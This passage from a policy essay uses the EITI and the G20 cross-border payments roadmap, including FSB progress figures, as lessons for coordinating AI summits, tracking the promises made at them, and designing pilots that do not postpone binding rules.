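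On its twentieth anniversary, EITI (2023) credited itself with a crucial role in promoting responsible resource management. The claim is reasonable if it refers to disclosure, but not if it refers to reducing corruption, where the evidence is too mixed.

Ministers would probably have stopped after the first country pilots if they had demanded proof of lower corruption by then. That would have been a mistake, because the pilots gave citizens information they had a good claim to see whether or not corruption fell. But a government that mainly wants less corruption also needs prosecutors and courts that can use the published figures. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator with the staff and power to act on an incident report.

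### The G20 roadmap for cross-border payments

The G20's work on international payments had much better assignments than any AI principle has had, along with numerical targets. Sending money abroad often costs too much and takes too long. Saudi Arabia made fixing this a priority when it held the G20 presidency in 2020, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) gave the G20 a plan that October.

The FSB first listed the problems and their causes. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, then proposed 19 "building blocks" to deal with seven causes. FSB (2020) organized these into a plan under five headings, from regulation to new payment systems, and gave each action to the expert body best suited to it. For instance, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, took on standards for the information that travels with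 a payment. The FSB coordinated the work and reported on it every year.

In 2021 the G20 added targets, most of them due by the end of 2027. For large payments between banks, everyday retail payments, and remittances (money that migrants send home), 75% should reach the recipient within an hour and the rest within one business day. The average retail payment should cost no more than 1%, and no route should cost more than 3%. The average cost of sending a $200 remittance should be 3% by 2030.

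After two years of broad studies, the FSB reduced the 19 building blocks to a shorter list of priorities and set a timetable for each. By October 2025 the international bodies had completed most of the actions. Yet the FSB conceded that ordinary users had seen no tangible improvement worldwide, and that satisfactory progress by the 2027 deadline was unlikely.

The latest figures, from the FSB's report of 16 November 2026, appear in 日本時事新聞's *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026).

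| Measure | 2023 | 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank payments that arrive within an hour | 53.8% | 57% | 75% by end of 2027 |
| Retail services that deliver within an hour | 34.2% | 32.9% | 75% by end of 2027 |
| Remittance services that deliver within an hour | 52.6% | 60% | 75% by end of 2027 |
| Retail routes that cost more than 3% | 23.7% | 15.1% | None by end of 2027 |
| Average cost of sending a $200 remittance | 6.3% | 5.7% | 3% or less by 2030 |

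At the average pace since 2023, large bank payments would reach their speed target around 2043 and remittances around 2032. The last expensive retail routes would disappear around 2031. The share of retail services that deliver within one business day fell from 74% to 59.8%, though this measure uses the times providers advertise rather than actual payment times.

Even the apparent fall in the cost of remittances comes mostly from a change in how it is measured. In 2026 the statisticians changed the amounts in some local currencies that count as "$200", to allow for exchange rates. 日本時事新聞 reports that without this change the average cost would have been 6.2%, almost the same as in 2023. The average cost of retail payments didn't fall, even though there were fewer very expensive routes.

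It is also hard to say how much of the progress the roadmap caused. The first full set of indicators dates from 2023, three years after the roadmap, so there are no matching figures from before it. Swift, the messaging network, attributes the improvement in large payments partly to a new standard data format, which the roadmap promoted but banks were already preparing to adopt. Organisers of an AI pilot can avoid the lack of a baseline by collecting figures before the pilot starts.

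### Why detailed assignments were not enough

The bodies with assignments mostly did what the G20 asked, but they couldn't make the changes that users would notice. The FSB can recommend that a country let non-bank companies use its payment system directly, but the FSB's decisions aren't binding, and neither it nor the CPMI runs a payment system. National parliaments, regulators, central banks and private banks had to make those changes, and the roadmap gave few of them a specific task.

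The FSB acknowledged in 2025 that countries had barely begun to carry out its legal and regulatory recommendations, which it had finished only in December 2024, three years before the deadline. In March 2026, more than five years into the project and 21 months before most targets were due, the FSB announced that it would ask members for national action plans (FSB 2026). Nearly all G20 members have said they will write one, but these plans would have been more useful in 2021.

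Varier reports in *Swift flags domestic payment delays as cross-border transfers get faster* that half of the payments on Swift's network reach the recipient's bank within 40 seconds and 75% within ten minutes. Swift says this puts the industry ahead of the G20's one-hour target, but the target covers the whole journey to the customer's account. The last step, from the recipient's bank to the account, takes up 80% of the average time, so it is the part that still needs work.

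Some governments moved in the opposite direction. In the FSB and CPMI's 2026 survey, 39 countries and territories required companies to keep certain data within their borders, up from 23 a year earlier. The survey's percentages imply about 74 replies in 2025 and 81 in 2026, so the seven extra respondents would account for less than half of the increase even if they all had such a rule. These rules make it harder to check payments for fraud, but governments adopt them for privacy and security reasons unrelated to the roadmap.

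The goals can also conflict, as the Atlantic Council's *Faster, cheaper, safer?* (2026) points out. A bank that has to deliver a payment within an hour has less time to check whether a criminal sent it. The roadmap set targets for speed and cost, but regulators couldn't use it to decide how much extra fraud to accept in order to meet them.

The G20 also did not change anyone's incentives. The fees it wants to reduce are income for banks and transfer companies. The FSB studied a route in sub-Saharan Africa and found that reliance on cash dollars, heavy reporting requirements and weak competition all contributed to high costs. A company with few competitors has little reason to lower its fees when an international body misses a target.

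The FSB similarly says in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) that further progress depends on action by individual countries, cooperation with companies and continued international support.

Drafters of AI taskings can ask, for each result they want, whose decision would produce it. Suppose G7 leaders want hospitals to receive a warning within four hours of an AI attack. That requires a common message format, which an international group can write. It also requires each health ministry to name an office that is open at night, and each developer to report promptly to its government. If the tasking covers only the format, the group may finish on time, but the hospitals will receive no warning.

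### Who keeps the work alive between hosts

Since 2020 the G20 presidency has passed from Saudi Arabia to six other countries in turn, but the payments work has continued because the FSB has permanent staff in Basel. The EITI has a permanent secretariat in Oslo. The AI summits have no permanent staff or secretariat, and each host starts with its own officials.

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues compared three ways to run the summits. Under a "troika", each host would run everything with help from the previous and next hosts. This is cheap and flexible, but officials may keep poor records and take their knowledge with them when they leave. A formal secretariat inside an international organisation would be steadier, but it would cost more and give hosts less freedom. They recommend a middle option, a small team that stays for several summits and is joined by staff whom each host appoints.

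They also propose that a core group of countries, including the United States and China, choose hosts two years in advance, and that officials and technical experts meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises. The interim meeting is particularly useful because it gives someone a reason to finish the work before leaders arrive.

The proposal has an acknowledged drawback. Leaders have put effort into these summits partly because they could shape them, so a host that has to follow somebody else's agenda may lose interest. The plan to bring the leading AI companies into the core group also needs care. Companies have information that governments need, but they shouldn't help decide whether they have kept their own promises. Observer status, which the proposal suggests if only countries can be members, would be safer.

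In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues report that the series has grown and that hosts have been announced through 2028, which gives future organisers more time to prepare. But its secretariat is still ad hoc and the host still sets the agenda, and they think this limits its effect on policy. They again recommend a more durable team.

Governments could start with three or four people keeping a public list of every summit promise. Each entry would give the responsible body, the due date and the highest step on the scale for which there is evidence. For the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, the list would show a product from twelve of the twenty signatories and much less evidence of changed behaviour. The staff would write to each late signatory and publish the reply. They would need no power over governments, but governments would have to agree to pay them.

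Partnership on AI doesn't have to wait for that agreement to begin the tracking it promised after the New Delhi summit. It planned to discuss past and future work at a UN technology conference in 2026 and at the UN's Global Dialogue. It also planned regular calls, starting in spring 2026, to prepare practical recommendations for Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

A nonprofit can keep tracking promises after a host loses interest, and it can criticise governments that a secretariat would have to work for. But it can't make anyone supply documents, and some of its partners are companies whose promises it tracks. It should publish the evidence behind every judgement so that outsiders can challenge any that are too lenient. Switzerland could help by putting the results on the Geneva agenda and asking each signatory that is behind on its promises to respond there.

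The payments roadmap shows that continuity isn't enough by itself. The FSB has measured the same targets every year since 2023 and has said publicly that they are likely to slip. No AI process has done as much, but this hasn't made the payments cheaper.

### Whether pilots and working groups postpone binding rules

Critics of these instruments argue that they give governments and companies a respectable way to avoid law. A company that opposes a rule can call for more evidence, join the pilot, and then ask for another pilot. Each request sounds reasonable, and the company stays free of the rule in the meantime. The delay matters especially for AI because a two-year trial may outlast several generations of models.

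The history of the EITI partly supports the critics. In June 2002, campaigners launched a coalition called Publish What You Pay, which wanted stock market regulators to require oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. The EITI, which Blair announced a few months later, was voluntary. The United States passed the first major law requiring such disclosure in 2010, eight years after the campaign began, and the European Union followed in 2013.

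It isn't clear that the voluntary scheme caused the delay. It may have helped legislators by showing that companies could publish these figures without losing their business. Passing a law didn't end the wait, and companies that had lost the argument over the principle could still contest the details. The American regulator's first rule failed in court, Congress cancelled the second in 2017, and the regulator didn't adopt a third until 2020.

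The best reply to the critics is that a binding rule needs a test method that works. Suppose a law bans any AI agent that leaks private data in more than half of its tests. Korea and Singapore ran the same scenarios on the same model and got results on opposite sides of that threshold. The company could have chosen the laboratory with the more favourable result, and a competitor could have gone to court with the other result. If legislators act before anyone solves this problem, they may pass a rule that nobody can enforce, and a failed law can discredit the next attempt.

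But this reply applies only to rules that depend on an unproven method. Requiring developers to tell the authorities when their agent has broken into another company doesn't need a pilot first, because developers can already do that. Governments can require the report now and use a pilot to improve the reporting form. They can also impose a general duty and leave the technical details to a later document, as the EU did with its code of practice for AI models.

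Where a trial is necessary, three things separate preparation from delay:

- **A decision date.** Ministers announce it before the trial begins, and a late report doesn't move it.
- **A named decider.** One minister, board or meeting has the authority to adopt or reject the result and has to explain its choice.
- **A published result.** Outsiders can see the figures, including the failures, before the decision.

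The EITI meets all three conditions, since countries have deadlines, its board decides on their status, and it publishes the outcome. The payments roadmap has a date and published results, but nobody is clearly responsible for deciding what happens if countries miss the targets. The FSB's *Cross Border Payments* records that its deputy secretary general has called for a debate about what to do after 2027. The Paris call of November 2026 meets fewer of the conditions, because its signatories promised to study whether to create a mechanism for cooperation on serious incidents but announced no date for the study and no one to decide on it.

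Ministers should also say what will happen if they make no decision by the deadline. If nothing changes by default, opponents of a rule gain from every request for more evidence. The nine governments could instead agree that developers must start using the tested form on 1 January unless the ministers publish a reason to reject it. A company that wanted to avoid the form would then have to help finish the trial on time and show what was wrong with the form.
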